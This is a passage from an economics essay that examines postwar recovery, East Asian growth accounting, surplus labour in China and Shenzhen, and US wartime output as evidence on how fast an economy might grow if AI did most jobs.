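
Productivity surged first, and capital per worker rose later. A simple shortage of machines would have produced the opposite order. Business investment also started low and then rose, and in Japan it went from 19 per cent of output in the 1950s to 26 per cent in the 1960s.

In their model, each machine uses the technology of the year it was built. A firm chooses how much capital to provide per worker when it designs the machine, and can't change this later. Economists call such capital "putty-clay", because it can be shaped like putty before it is built but is as rigid as fired clay afterwards. If a war destroys a fifth of the machines, the workers who ran them can't just move to the remaining ones. Output falls by 17 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in the standard model, and many people lose their jobs.

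Recovery then has two stages. At first, firms build many cheap machines to employ the idle workers, and because the designs are modern, productivity rises quickly even though investment is modest. Once most people have work, firms build more expensive machines that provide more capital per worker. The capital-output ratio therefore falls and later rises, as it did in both countries. When Gilchrist and Williams assumed that the better designs became available over several years, the model gave returns of 12 per cent in the early 1950s and 22 per cent in the late 1950s, which is at least believable.

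The model's match to West Germany's catch-up is less impressive than it looks, because the size of the technology gap was chosen to reproduce it. The model does explain the order of events, but it misses the continued rise in Japanese investment during the 1960s. Still, unlike the standard model, it captures the fact that a better technology raises output only as fast as firms can build the machines that use it.

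### What held growth back, and when

West Germany first lacked coal and transport, and then money that sellers would accept. The evidence for this is strong, because output doubled between 1946 and 1950 while capital grew by only about 5 per cent. In the early 1950s the country had idle workers and idle machines in different places, so a shortage of housing limited growth. For the rest of the decade, how fast firms could install modern machines probably mattered most in both West Germany and Japan, although that conclusion depends heavily on Gilchrist and Williams's model.

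By 1960 West Germany had run out of spare workers. Total hours then fell by 0.8 per cent a year, even though employers recruited in southern Europe. Capital grew faster than in the 1950s, yet output growth halved, partly because the country had already made the easiest productivity gains. Japan still had farm workers to move into industry and a wider technology gap to close.

Growth of 20 per cent a year between 1946 and 1950 is not a precedent for an undamaged economy, which has no plants sitting idle for lack of coal. Even damaged economies rarely grow that fast. *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026) examines 158 conflicts that ended between 1946 and 2024 and finds that recovery was usually slow even where peace lasted. Employment recovered, but investment and productivity remained weak, and surviving firms struggled to get financing.

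The German rebound is evidence that managers and markets can cope with growth far above 10 per cent a year when people are returning to familiar work. For two years running, firms hired, suppliers delivered and customers bought about 25 per cent more each year. Managers and markets might cope much less well if the factories, products and methods were all new.

West Germany in the 1960s is a better guide to an undamaged economy, and it weakens premise 3, the claim that the old limits will still hold when AI does much of the work. A shortage of workers was one of the main limits on its growth, and machines that could do most jobs would remove that limit. But other shortages could still hold output down. In the winter of 1946, West Germany had more people and more industrial plant than before the war, but it produced half as much because it lacked coal.

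## Investment in East Asia and its diminishing returns

South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, unlike West Germany, began their growth spurts with few factories and had to build them. How fast a country can build factories depends on what share of its output it saves, how much it can borrow, how much extra output the new capital yields, and whether anyone can supply the machines.

All three raised investment greatly. *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994) gives the shares below for them, adjusted for price changes. China's shares come from its official statistics.

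| Economy | Investment share of output at the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 11% (1960) | 38% (1980), 47% (1984) |
| South Korea | about 5% (early 1950s) | 20% (mid-1960s), 30% (early 1980s), nearly 40% (1991) |
| Taiwan | about 10% (early 1950s) | 27% (1975), then around 20% |
| China | about a third (2000) | just under half (2011) |

Hong Kong grew nearly as fast as Singapore with a roughly constant investment share, so a rising share wasn't essential.

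### What a high investment share can do

Each year, investment adds to the capital stock, while wear and tear reduces it. Dividing both by the existing stock gives the growth rate of capital:

capital growth = investment share ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation rate

The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output. Suppose a country invests 40 per cent of its output, has a ratio of 2.5, and loses 5 per cent of its capital to depreciation each year. Its capital then grows by 0.40 / 2.5 − 0.05 = 11 per cent a year. If capital's share of income is 0.35, that adds about 3.9 percentage points to output growth. Raising investment to 60 per cent of output would make capital grow by 19 per cent a year and add about 6.7 points.

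Singapore in the 1980s provides a check on the formula. It invested around 40 per cent of its output, and its capital-output ratio averaged 2.8, according to Fernald and Neiman (2011). With 5 per cent depreciation, the formula gives capital growth of 9.3 per cent a year, close to Young's estimate of 9.1 per cent.

The boost from extra investment fades because capital grows faster than output, which raises the capital-output ratio. The same investment share then adds a smaller percentage to the capital stock, and more of that investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. The table below shows output growth in the example, assuming that additional workers and rising TFP always contribute 4 percentage points a year.

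| Investment share | At first | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.9% | 7.2% | 6.8% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 10.7% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 16.3% | 10.1% | 8.2% | 6.9% | 6.2% |

All three rows end at the same growth rate, because in the long run capital can only grow as fast as output. Extra investment raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. A country that invests 60 per cent of its output eventually produces 24 per cent more than one that invests 40 per cent, but its people consume about 17 per cent less, because so much of what it produces goes into maintaining and expanding the capital stock. Krugman (1994), in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, called an investment share of 40 per cent amazingly high and said that 70 per cent "would be ridiculous".

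Saving alone therefore couldn't produce growth of 20 per cent a year. If workers and TFP contribute 4 points, capital has to contribute the other 16, which means growing by 46 per cent a year. At a capital-output ratio of 2.5, that would take investment equal to 127 per cent of output. Foreign loans might cover the shortfall briefly, but the required share would rise every year as the capital-output ratio rose.

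A country could hold its capital-output ratio at 2.5 and grow by 20 per cent a year while investing 62.5 per cent of its output. But workers and TFP would have to contribute 13 percentage points of that growth. Population growth could not come close to supplying that, though machines that did workers' jobs might.

### Counting the inputs in four economies

The economist Young tried to measure how much of the growth in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan remained after a careful count of the inputs. He divided capital into five types, such as machinery and transport equipment, and workers by sex, age and education. He weighted each group of workers by its earnings, on the usual assumption that better-paid workers add more to output. To estimate the capital stock, he added up past investment and subtracted depreciation.

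For South Korea and Taiwan he left out agriculture, where land is important and hard to measure. The TFP figures therefore also exclude the gain from moving farm workers into industry. The table breaks down growth in percentage points a year, using his continuous growth rates and his income shares.

| Economy | Period | Output growth | From capital | From labour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1966–91 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
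| Singapore | 1966–90 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea | 1966–90 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan | 1966–90 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

These TFP figures are unremarkable. Comparable studies that Young cites put TFP growth at 3.0 per cent a year in France between 1950 and 1973, 4.1 per cent in Japan between 1952 and 1973, and 2.0 per cent in Brazil between 1950 and 1980. The four economies were exceptional in how fast they added capital and workers. Growth in Singapore's output per worker also slowed, as the formula predicts. Adjusted for education and other characteristics, it fell from 9.2 per cent a year in the late 1960s to 2.7 per cent in the 1970s and 0.2 per cent in the 1980s.

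When Young set his guess of each economy's initial capital stock to zero or doubled it, his estimates of TFP growth changed by at most 0.4 percentage points a year. Some earlier researchers had found TFP growth of about 4 per cent a year in South Korea, and Young traced much of the difference from his own estimate to their counting farmland as capital. Because the amount of land hardly changes, including it made total capital seem to grow slowly even while factories and equipment grew by more than 10 per cent a year, so more of the growth in output was attributed to TFP.

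Statisticians had not adjusted at least 40 per cent of Singapore's recorded manufacturing output for price changes, and Young called his own estimates for the country's manufacturing sector grossly inaccurate. The version published in 1995 reached the same broad conclusion about all four economies.

Krugman brought these findings to a wide audience in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, where he compared Singapore with the Soviet Union of the 1950s. Both had grown by mobilising workers and capital. In Singapore, the share of the population in work rose from 27 to 51 per cent between 1966 and 1990, and Krugman pointed out that this share couldn't double again. He also argued that a country that had just put most of its workforce through secondary school couldn't give the next generation doctorates. He concluded that growth would slow.

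Krugman didn't claim that all fast growth in Asia was of this kind. Japan had combined heavy investment with rapid gains in efficiency, but its growth had slowed anyway. If the trends of the decade before 1973 had continued, Japan would have overtaken the United States in income per person by 1985. It still hadn't when Krugman was writing.

### A second estimate from wages and returns

All output becomes someone's income, so economists can also estimate TFP growth from what workers and owners of capital earn. If output rises faster than inputs, then wages, the earnings of each unit of capital, or both must rise. The dual method adds the growth rates of these two, weighted by labor's and capital's shares of income, while the more common primal method compares the growth of output with that of inputs. With perfect data and competitive markets, both methods give the same answer.

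Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, applied the dual method to the same four economies. If Singapore had piled up capital without becoming more productive, the return on capital should have fallen steeply. Hsieh found that it had stayed constant. Fernald and Neiman set the two sets of estimates side by side for roughly 1970 to 1990, in per cent a year after inflation:

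| | Singapore | Taiwan | South Korea | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages (implied by Young) | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Wages (Hsieh) | 3.1 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Earnings per unit of capital (implied by Young) | −3.0 | −3.4 | −4.3 | 0.1 |
| Earnings per unit of capital (Hsieh) | 0.4 | −1.1 | −4.1 | −0.6 |
| TFP (Young) | −0.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| TFP (Hsieh) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

In Singapore, workers received about 52 per cent of income, so TFP growth is 0.52 times wage growth plus 0.48 times growth in the return on capital. Hsieh's figures give 0.52 × 3.1 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 1.8 per cent a year, and Young's give 0.52 × 1.8 − 0.48 × 3.0 = −0.5 per cent. The return on capital accounts for about 1.6 percentage points of the gap and wages for about 0.7.

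Young replied to an earlier version of Hsieh's work in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs* (1998). He argued that Hsieh had made errors of calculation and method, and that correcting them brought the dual estimates close to his own. He also rejected the suggestion that Singapore's national accounts overstated investment, and pointed to other data in which returns to capital fell.

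Fernald and Neiman offer another explanation, in which Young and Hsieh both measured something real. Singapore gave multinational and state-linked firms tax breaks and cheap finance. They estimate that these firms held about two thirds of the country's capital, and that using it cost them about 9 per cent of its value a year, compared with 13 per cent for other firms. Hsieh's measures, such as bank lending rates and the ratio of company earnings to share prices, described the less favoured firms fairly well but left out the subsidies and most of the fall in monopoly profits.

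Falling profits account for 1.4 percentage points of the 3.4-point gap between the two growth rates for earnings per unit of capital. Lower taxes account for 0.9 points and the shift of capital towards favoured firms for 0.5, leaving 0.6 unexplained. Fernald and Neiman's own estimate of technological progress in Singapore is slightly negative and close to Young's.

That seems the best reading of the evidence, although their division of the economy into favoured and other firms is crude and the disagreement about wages remains. The gap between the methods also persisted after the boom. *Singapore's Productivity Puzzle*, published by Singapore's trade ministry, found that the dual method again gave faster TFP growth than the primal method for 1997–2009.

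The dispute matters less for a growth ceiling than its fame suggests, because even on Hsieh's figures, inputs account for more than half of growth in Taiwan and more than three quarters in Singapore. South Korea provides about as direct a measurement of diminishing returns as economists have. Both methods show that the earnings of each unit of capital there fell by more than 4 per cent a year, and so more than halved in two decades.

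### How much of China's growth came from capital

Estimates for China vary much more, partly because economists disagree about how fast it grew. Official growth averaged 8.0 per cent a year between 1978 and 1998. Young argued in a 2003 article, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *How fast did China grow?* (2004), that Chinese enterprises had systematically underreported inflation and that this added 2.5 percentage points a year to measured growth outside agriculture.

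Cai and Lu (2015) attribute nearly half of three decades of Chinese growth to capital, about a third to TFP, and nearly a quarter to a favourable age structure. Wu (2024) attributes only 0.55 points of China's 8 per cent annual growth to TFP, and 4.3 points to infrastructure, including its spillovers to other industries. He finds that workers moving between industries added 0.75 points a year to TFP, but capital moving between industries took away 0.74 points, and infrastructure accounted for the largest part of that loss. If Wu is right, China directed so much capital to less productive uses that it lost nearly all the gain from moving workers to more productive ones.

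Even so, capital accumulation can't have been the original cause of most of the growth. *Understanding China's Growth* (Zhu 2012) reports that China's output per person grew by more than 8 per cent a year, rising from one fortieth of the American level in 1978 to almost a fifth when the paper was written. At 8 per cent, output per person rises tenfold in 30 years. If extra capital were the only cause, and capital's share of income were 0.35, capital per person would have had to rise about 700-fold and the capital-output ratio about 70-fold, and the actual increases were far smaller.

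This calculation is compatible with Cai and Lu's large figure for capital because growth accounting attributes growth to capital even when capital grows only as fast as output. Suppose better methods and better jobs make output grow by 10 per cent a year, and the country keeps investing the same share of it. Capital then also grows by 10 per cent a year, and 3.5 points of growth are attributed to it, although nobody saved a larger share of their income. Growth would have been slower without the capital, but capital could grow that fast for decades only because something else kept raising output. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of South Korea and Taiwan.

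*Neoclassical China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao) builds this into a model in which households decide how much to save and TFP catches up with the leader's. Given the observed changes in TFP, the model reproduces growth reasonably well in China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. This is some evidence that a common process drove growth in all six, despite their different governments and policies. In the five besides China, TFP growth kept declining after the fastest years. If China follows them, the model projects that the US economy will be growing faster than China's by 2034.

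There is good evidence that each unit of investment in China now yields less growth than it used to. A Chinese state newspaper, cited by Alice Li in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the incremental capital-output ratio, which is investment divided by the increase in output, rose from 2.84 in 2008 to 9.44 in 2023. A higher ratio means that growth takes more investment. These figures appear to use current prices, however, and high inflation in 2008 would make that year's ratio look unusually low. China invested a little over 40 per cent of its output in both years, while real growth fell from nearly 10 per cent to a little over 5. Calculated with real growth, the ratio rose from somewhat above 4 to about 8, which is still a large deterioration.

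Part of this is normal as an economy develops. In *China's Economic Ascendancy?*, the economist Stephen Roach contrasts China's soaring capital-output ratio with a slight rise in Japan and a decline in the United States, but warns against comparing a developing economy directly with two developed ones. The incremental ratio also rises whenever growth slows and the investment share stays the same, even if the cause is a shrinking workforce. In its 2026 report on China, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lists fewer workers, lower returns to investment and slower productivity growth as separate reasons to expect growth to slow further.

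### Machines and customers from abroad

An investment share measures spending, but a country can't produce anything with that money until the machines arrive. East Asian economies could buy machines from countries that already made them. Foreign suppliers were so important in the early years that Young used imports to estimate unrecorded investment. For Hong Kong before 1961, he used the machinery and equipment that it imported and did not re-export. For early construction in Singapore, he used cement imports, because the country produced no cement until 1961.

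By 1990, foreign direct investment, in which a foreign company builds or buys a business, was equal to nearly half of all investment in Singapore but only 1 per cent in South Korea. Fast growth therefore didn't require foreign ownership, but both countries could use export earnings to buy equipment that would have taken them many years to learn to make.

Trade can also delay diminishing returns. *Growth and Interdependence* (Ventura 1997) uses this to explain the very fast growth of East Asia's exporters. Suppose making clothes takes $10,000 of equipment per worker and making chemicals takes $100,000. A closed economy that saves heavily and builds chemical plants soon has more chemicals than its people want, so the price of chemicals falls, and the return on the plants falls with it.

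A small open economy can instead move workers from clothing to chemicals, sell the chemicals abroad and import clothes. Capital per worker rises in the economy as a whole but stays the same within each industry, so the return on capital need not fall. This works until everyone has left the clothing industry, or until the country exports enough to push down the world price of chemicals.

Fernald and Neiman find some support for this. Capital's share of production costs rose in most of the four economies, as we would expect if workers were moving into industries that use more capital. But the steep fall in South Korean returns shows that exporting didn't prevent diminishing returns there, though it may have slowed them. China has even more difficulty finding enough foreign customers because of its size, and the IMF's directors noted in 2026 that exports may contribute less to its growth in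 future.

Foreign machinery and foreign customers therefore belong among the special advantages in premise 2, and the world as a whole would have neither. If a country with 1 per cent of world output spends an extra tenth of its output on imported machines, demand for them rises by 0.1 per cent of world output, which foreign factories can probably meet. If every country did the same, machine makers would have to supply extra machines worth a tenth of world output, and they would first have to build many of the factories to make them.

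## Moving workers from farms to factories

In East Asia's fast-growing economies, many of the workers in new factories came from farms. Labour reallocation includes three changes: more people take jobs; people who already have jobs work longer hours or, after more schooling, do more valuable work; and workers move from less productive jobs to more productive ones.

Young measured all three in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan from 1966 to about 1990. The rising share of people in work accounted for 2.6 percentage points of Singapore's annual growth in output per person, 1.2 to 1.3 points in South Korea and Taiwan, and 1 point in Hong Kong. Hours barely changed, except in Hong Kong, where they fell. Better schooling made the effective supply of labour grow about 1 per cent a year faster in each economy. In South Korea, the share of workers with at least some secondary education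 rose from 27 to 75 per cent.

Such gains run out, as Krugman argued about Singapore. The supply of farm workers runs out too, but in a poor country it can last for decades.

### Lewis's model of surplus labour

*Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (Lewis, 1954) explained how a poor country could expand its industry for many years without running short of workers. Lewis divided the economy into a capitalist sector, which uses machinery and hires people for profit, and a subsistence sector of small farmers, street traders, porters and servants. The subsistence sector has so many people that some could leave without reducing its output. If one of four brothers leaves a tiny family farm, the other three can work harder and bring in the same harvest. Lewis called the supply of labour unlimited when more people want jobs at the going wage than firms can employ.

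Factories have to pay more than people can earn on the land, usually at least 30 per cent more, but they don't have to raise wages as they expand. Their owners therefore keep nearly all the gains from new machines and methods, and they reinvest some of those gains and hire more people. Lewis used this to explain how a country that saves 4 or 5 per cent of its income comes to save 12 to 15 per cent: most saving comes out of profits, and profits become a larger share of national income.

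Unlimited labour also prevents diminishing returns to capital. Since each new machine gets a new worker, output in the capitalist sector can grow as fast as its capital. Suppose the sector has a capital-output ratio of 2.5, loses 5 per cent of its capital to depreciation each year and pays half its output in wages. If the owners reinvest all their profits, the sector can grow by 0.5 / 2.5 − 0.05 = 15 per cent a year for as long as the surplus labour lasts. If they reinvest only half, it grows by 5 per cent.

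Lewis thought a shortage of skilled workers would hold up expansion only briefly, because employers or the government could train more. He saw capital and natural resources as the lasting limits. In one of his examples, employing 1 per cent more people takes an investment of 3 per cent of national income. At that ratio, adding 20 per cent to the workforce every year would take 60 per cent of national income.

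The process ends when capital has caught up with the number of available workers. Firms then have to compete for workers, so wages rise and profits shrink. Economists call this the Lewis turning point. Expansion can stop earlier if farmers don't grow more food as industry expands, because food becomes more expensive and factories have to pay their workers more to cover it. Higher farm productivity can also push up factory wages, because people who live better on the land will demand more pay to leave it.

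### What the move itself adds to growth

Suppose a farm worker produces 1 unit a year and a factory worker produces 4, and 60 per cent of workers are on farms. Average output per worker is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 units. If 1 per cent of the workforce moves from farms to factories in a year, average output rises by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 units, or 1.4 per cent. The table shows how this growth rate changes as the share of workers on farms falls.

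| Share of workers on farms | Growth added if 1% of the workforce moves each year | Growth added if 2% moves |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 40% | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 20% | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The contribution to growth shrinks over time because the same gain is a smaller fraction of a larger output. It ends when people stop moving, so the gain is a level effect, which raises output but not its long-run growth rate. With everyone in factories, average output would be 4 units, or 82 per cent above its starting level. If the move took 30 years, it would add an average of 2 percentage points a year to growth over that period.

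A wider productivity gap between factories and farms can add only a limited amount to growth. Even if farm workers produced nothing, average output per worker would rise only as fast as the share of workers in factories. If that share rose from 40 to 41 per cent, average output would rise by 2.5 per cent.

The example is generous in assuming that every newcomer has as much equipment as existing factory workers. Somebody has to pay for that equipment, and growth accounting would attribute part of the gain to capital. But if farms lose no output when people leave, as Lewis thought possible, the first year's gain is 1.8 per cent rather than 1.4.

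### How fast East Asia left the land

In Japan's censuses, the share of workers in farming, forestry and fishing fell from about 41 per cent in 1955 to 19 per cent in 1970. China's farm share fell from 69 per cent in 1978 to 32 per cent in 2004, according to *Growth and structural transformation in China* (2008). Dekle and Vandenbroucke (2006), in *A Quantitative Analysis of China's Structural Transformation*, reported a much smaller fall, from over 70 per cent to just under 50 per cent by 2003. Such shares are hard to measure because many rural people both farm and do other work.

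Young reported that between 1966 and 1990, employment outside farming grew by 5.4 per cent a year in South Korea, while total employment grew by 2.8 per cent. In Taiwan the figures were 4.6 and 3.1 per cent. The table converts these figures to a common measure and adds estimates of how much the move out of farming contributed to growth in output per worker.

| Economy | Period | Annual growth in the share of workers outside farming | Contribution to annual growth in output per worker |
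|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1955–70 | 2.1% | about 1.4 points, if the gap was fourfold |
| South Korea | 1966–90 | 2.6% | 0.7 points |
| Taiwan | 1966–90 | 1.5% | 0.6 points |
| China | 1978–2004 | 3.1% | 1.0 to 1.9 points |

The figure for Japan comes only from applying the two-sector example to its farm shares. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan are growth in output per worker across the whole economy minus growth in output per worker outside farming. By the same measure, the move contributed more than these averages in some decades, adding 2.2 percentage points a year in Taiwan in the 1970s and 1.6 points in South Korea in the 1980s.

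The estimates for China cover slightly different periods. Dekle and Vandenbroucke attributed 1.9 of 5.7 points of annual growth in output per worker to the move out of farming. Martinez Oliva cites an estimate of about 1.4 points. In *Accounting for China's Growth*, Brandt and Zhu (2010) used a model of the economy to estimate how much slower growth would have been if workers had stayed in farming. They got the lowest of the three figures, 0.97 points a year between 1978 and 2007.

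Brandt and Zhu's explanation is that most people who left farming in China went to work for non-state firms, which were short of capital. Even in 2007, state firms received more than half of non-farm investment but employed only 13 per cent of non-farm workers. Returns to capital in non-state firms had stayed above 50 per cent a year since the early 1990s. If capital had flowed to wherever it earned most, output per worker would have grown about 1.6 percentage points a year faster.

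Even by the highest of these estimates, most of the growth had other causes. Brandt and Zhu found that productivity growth within firms outside the state sector mattered far more, and that without it output per worker would have grown 3.8 percentage points a year more slowly. That productivity growth also created many of the jobs that drew people off the land, so economists can't simply add the contributions together.

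How quickly workers left farms depended on how many people firms wanted to hire. *Business Cycle during Structural Change* shows that China's workers left farming faster in booms and that the move stalled in recessions, as one would expect if people were waiting for jobs.

### Household registration and the end of China's surplus

Many Chinese farm workers would have moved sooner if the government had let them. In 1958 it introduced the *hukou*, a household registration system that tied people to the village or city of their birth. It wanted to keep enough people on the land to feed the industrial cities. The system almost stopped migration to the cities (Athukorala and Wei, 2015, *Economic Transition and Labour Market Dynamics in China*). By the end of 1978, the government had also sent 17 million young people from the cities to the countryside.

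From the early 1980s the government gradually relaxed the rules, but migrants without local registration still lacked equal access to schools, subsidised housing and social insurance. Many therefore went to the cities while young and single, and returned home to start a family. This reduced the number of workers available to city employers at any one time. Even so, by 2015 almost 300 million people lived and worked outside the area or sector in which they were registered, according to *The Effect of Migration Policy on Growth, Structural Change, and Regional Inequality* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2020).

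Economists disagree about when the surplus ended. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2010), in *China Has Reached the Lewis Turning Point*, studied rural wages in six provinces. If villages still had workers to spare, wages should have stayed flat, at least in the slack season, when farms need few people. They found that real wages had clearly been rising since 2003, even in the slack season. In three poor counties in Gansu province, the share of workers employed outside their home county grew slowly for a decade, then jumped from 28 to 41 per cent between 2003 and 2006.

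*Chronicle of a Decline Foretold* (Das and N'Diaye, 2013), an International Monetary Fund paper, dated the turning point much later. It estimated that China still had 151 million surplus workers in 2010 and would reach the turning point between 2020 and 2025, mainly because its population was ageing. These estimates came from a statistical model of labour supply and demand fitted to only 19 years of national data.

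Ge and Yang (2011), in *Labor Market Developments in China*, doubted that there was a turning point. In their data, rural and urban wages had risen together throughout, as they would in an ordinary labour market. Athukorala and Wei reviewed the debate and judged the evidence mixed. They stressed that barriers to migration can leave city factories short of workers while villages still have too many.

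The wage surveys seem to be the best of this evidence, because China's employment statistics are poor. They suggest that workers were already becoming scarcer in the mid-2000s, even if some villages still had people to spare. But growth did not slow when wages began to rise. By the World Bank's figures, China grew fastest in the decade from 2001 to 2011, and Hao and colleagues report that the share of workers in farming halved between 2000 and 2015. After the turning point, firms must pay more for each worker, but the economy still gains from each worker who moves from a farm to a factory until the productivity gap between the two closes.

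### Shenzhen, a city with a country to draw on

Shenzhen borders Hong Kong. In 1980, when the city had about 330,000 people, the Chinese government made part of it a special economic zone, where it tried out market policies and welcomed foreign investors. Few places have come closer to having unlimited labour, because Shenzhen could recruit workers from all over China. It could also attract money and firms from Hong Kong and the rest of the country, and sell to the world.

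The table uses population and output figures from Shen (2008), *Urban Growth and Sustainable Development in Shenzhen City 1980-2006*, and later ones from the city's official website, Shenzhen Government Online. The 2012 growth rate comes from China Briefing's *Shenzhen GDP Growth Rate Lowest Since 1979* (2013). The last column compares the city's output per resident with China's in the same year, which avoids adjusting for inflation.

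| Period | Annual growth in output | Population (millions) | Annual population growth | Output per resident (China = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–90 | over 30% in most years | 0.33 to 1.68 | 17.7% | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| 1990–2000 | over 30% in most years until 1994, then 14–20% | 1.68 to 7.01 | 15.4% | 5.3 to 4.2 |
| 2000–06 | 14–20% | 7.01 to 8.46 | 3.2% | 4.2 to 4.3 |
| 2006–24 | 10% in 2012, 5.5% on average in 2020–24 | 8.46 to 17.98 | 4.3% | |

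In 2020 Shenzhen's mayor said the city's GDP had grown by an average of 20.7 per cent a year over the previous 40 years (Xinhua, *China's Shenzhen sees 20.7 pct annual GDP growth over 4 decades*, 2020). That is about twice the fastest ten-year rate of any large country, sustained for four times as long.

Much of this growth came from adding people. China Briefing gives average growth of 27 per cent a year for 1980–2006, while the population grew by 13.3 per cent a year. Output per resident therefore grew by 1.27 / 1.133 − 1, or about 12 per cent a year, which is still very fast but not far above the 10 per cent a year at which China as a whole grew in its best decade. Growth per worker was probably slower than 12 per cent, because so many of the newcomers were of working age.

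Shenzhen gained most of its lead over the rest of China in the early 1980s. Its output per resident rose from 1.8 times the national figure in 1980 to 5.6 times in 1985, then slipped to a little over four times. If prices rose at about the same rate in the city and the country, output per resident grew no faster in Shenzhen than in China as a whole after 1985. The city's total output grew faster than the country's mainly because its population did.

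Shenzhen could equip its new workers because outsiders paid for much of the equipment. Shen's figures imply that investment in 1985 was roughly 80 per cent of the city's output, more than any country could have saved from its own income. By 2006 the share had fallen to 22 per cent. Foreign investors supplied about a quarter of total investment between 1981 and 2006, and domestic investors supplied the rest.

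Land and construction don't seem to have slowed the city's growth much. Planners had expected the special economic zone to reach a million people in 2000, but it did so around 1989. Its built-up area grew from under 3 square kilometres before the 1980s to 48 in 1985 and 136 in 2000. Recorded living space per person in the zone nearly doubled between 1985 and 2000, though the data probably leave out many migrants in the worst housing.

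Raising each worker's output was harder. According to Brookings (2016), Shenzhen began as a flexible, low-cost production zone and moved towards more specialised work from the 1990s. The city encouraged foreign companies to make longer-term investments through large domestic and state-owned firms, and drew on its growing universities. Skills and technology spread faster than they had in Western economies generations earlier, but the people who had come to do simple assembly work, or those who came after them, still took years to master more valuable industries. Sales could also limit growth, and the mayor blamed the 2012 slowdown on weak global demand.

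Labour also became scarcer. Shenzhen's population growth fell to about 3 per cent a year after 2000, and in 2004 newspapers began to report worker shortages in the surrounding province of Guangdong. By then the city was too big to keep multiplying its workforce by attracting migrants. To grow as fast as it had in the 1990s, it would have had to reach 29 million people by 2010.

Shenzhen shows that managers and officials can cope with growth of more than 20 per cent a year for decades, even when the factories and most of the workers are new. But like the oil exporters and Macao, it depended on a much larger economy for people, capital and customers.

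### A workforce that grows as fast as it can be paid for

If AI could do most jobs, a firm could add workers whenever it liked by buying the hardware and electricity to run them. Each would do the job about as well as a trained person, and the price would stay roughly the same however many the firm bought. Lewis's model is a good place to start thinking about this situation.

In that model, wages begin to rise when the subsistence sector runs out of spare workers. Machine workers would remove that limit, because factories could always build more of them. Profits would no longer shrink for lack of labour, so growth would depend on how much of its income the economy reinvested, and on how much machine workers and their equipment cost compared with what they produced. Lewis's other limits would remain. Electricity, minerals and land might become more expensive if their supply lagged behind the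 rest of the economy, as food does in his model.

The gain from moving people off farms would not recur with AI. In the two-sector example, output rises because people leave work that produces little, but AI workers would not come from less productive jobs. Some people might move into less productive jobs if AI took over office work.

Plentiful labour is not enough for fast growth. Lewis named Egypt, India and Jamaica as countries with surplus workers, but none is on the Commission on Growth and Development's list of 13 long-run fast growers. The fast growers also had capital, foreign technology and customers.

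The historical record can't show how fast an economy would grow if the extra workers were skilled from the start, because no country has ever been able to double its number of engineers and managers in a year. Lewis's surplus workers were unskilled, and a country had to train them before they could do more demanding work. They also spent most of their wages on living expenses, so the economy could not reinvest that income. A machine worker would need power and repairs, but its owner could spend the rest of its earnings on building more machine workers.

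## War production in the 1940s

Unlike East Asia's fast growers, the United States in 1940 had no richer countries to copy, yet its output grew by almost 18 per cent a year over the next three years. For most of that time the government would buy nearly any weapon that factories could make and could order them to stop making other things. The war is therefore the closest thing on record to a test of how fast a frontier economy can grow when demand does not limit it.

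### Growth, work and consumption

The growth rates below are BEA figures from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product*. The other figures come from *Wartime Prosperity?* (Higgs, 1992). Unemployment and defence work are shares of the whole labour force, including the armed forces, for fiscal years ending in June. Defence work covers soldiers, the military's civilian staff and workers in military supply industries.

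| Year | Growth in real GDP | Unemployed | In defence work | Real consumption per person (1939 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 8.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 104 |
| 1941 | 17.7% | 12.0% | 8.5% | 109 |
| 1942 | 18.9% | 7.0% | 25.7% | 104 |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 3.0% | 39.4% | 102 |
| 1944 | 7.9% | 1.3% | 40.3% | 102 |
| 1945 | −1.0% | 1.3% | 39.2% | 107 |
| 1946 | −11.6% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 126 |

Output grew by 10.3 per cent a year in the decade from 1933, the worst year of the Great Depression, calculated from the levels in BEA's *Real Gross Domestic Product*. Japan grew about as fast in the 1960s, so premise 1 again only just holds. Much of this growth after 1933 was recovery, since output that year was 26 per cent below its 1929 level. From 1929 to 1944, growth averaged 5.1 per cent a year.

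The composition of output changed even faster than its size. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) reports that government purchases rose from 9 per cent of GDP at the start of the war to 44 per cent in 1945. These figures include civilian spending, but the military accounted for most of the increase. The share of the labour force in defence work rose from under 2 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in three years.

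People also worked more. Between 1940 and 1944, the share of people aged 14 and over in civilian jobs rose from 48 to 58 per cent, as teenagers left school, women took paid work and older people came out of retirement. The average working week in manufacturing lengthened from 38 to 45 hours. Manufacturing also became more dangerous, with disabling injuries per hour worked up by more than 30 per cent at their peak in 1943.

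During the war, people could buy about as much as before or slightly less. Official figures show that total consumption rose by 4 or 5 per cent between 1941 and 1944, roughly as fast as the population. Higgs used a price index that allows for the inflation that price controls hid, and found that consumption per person fell by 6 per cent between 1941 and 1943. Private investment fell by 64 per cent over the same two years.

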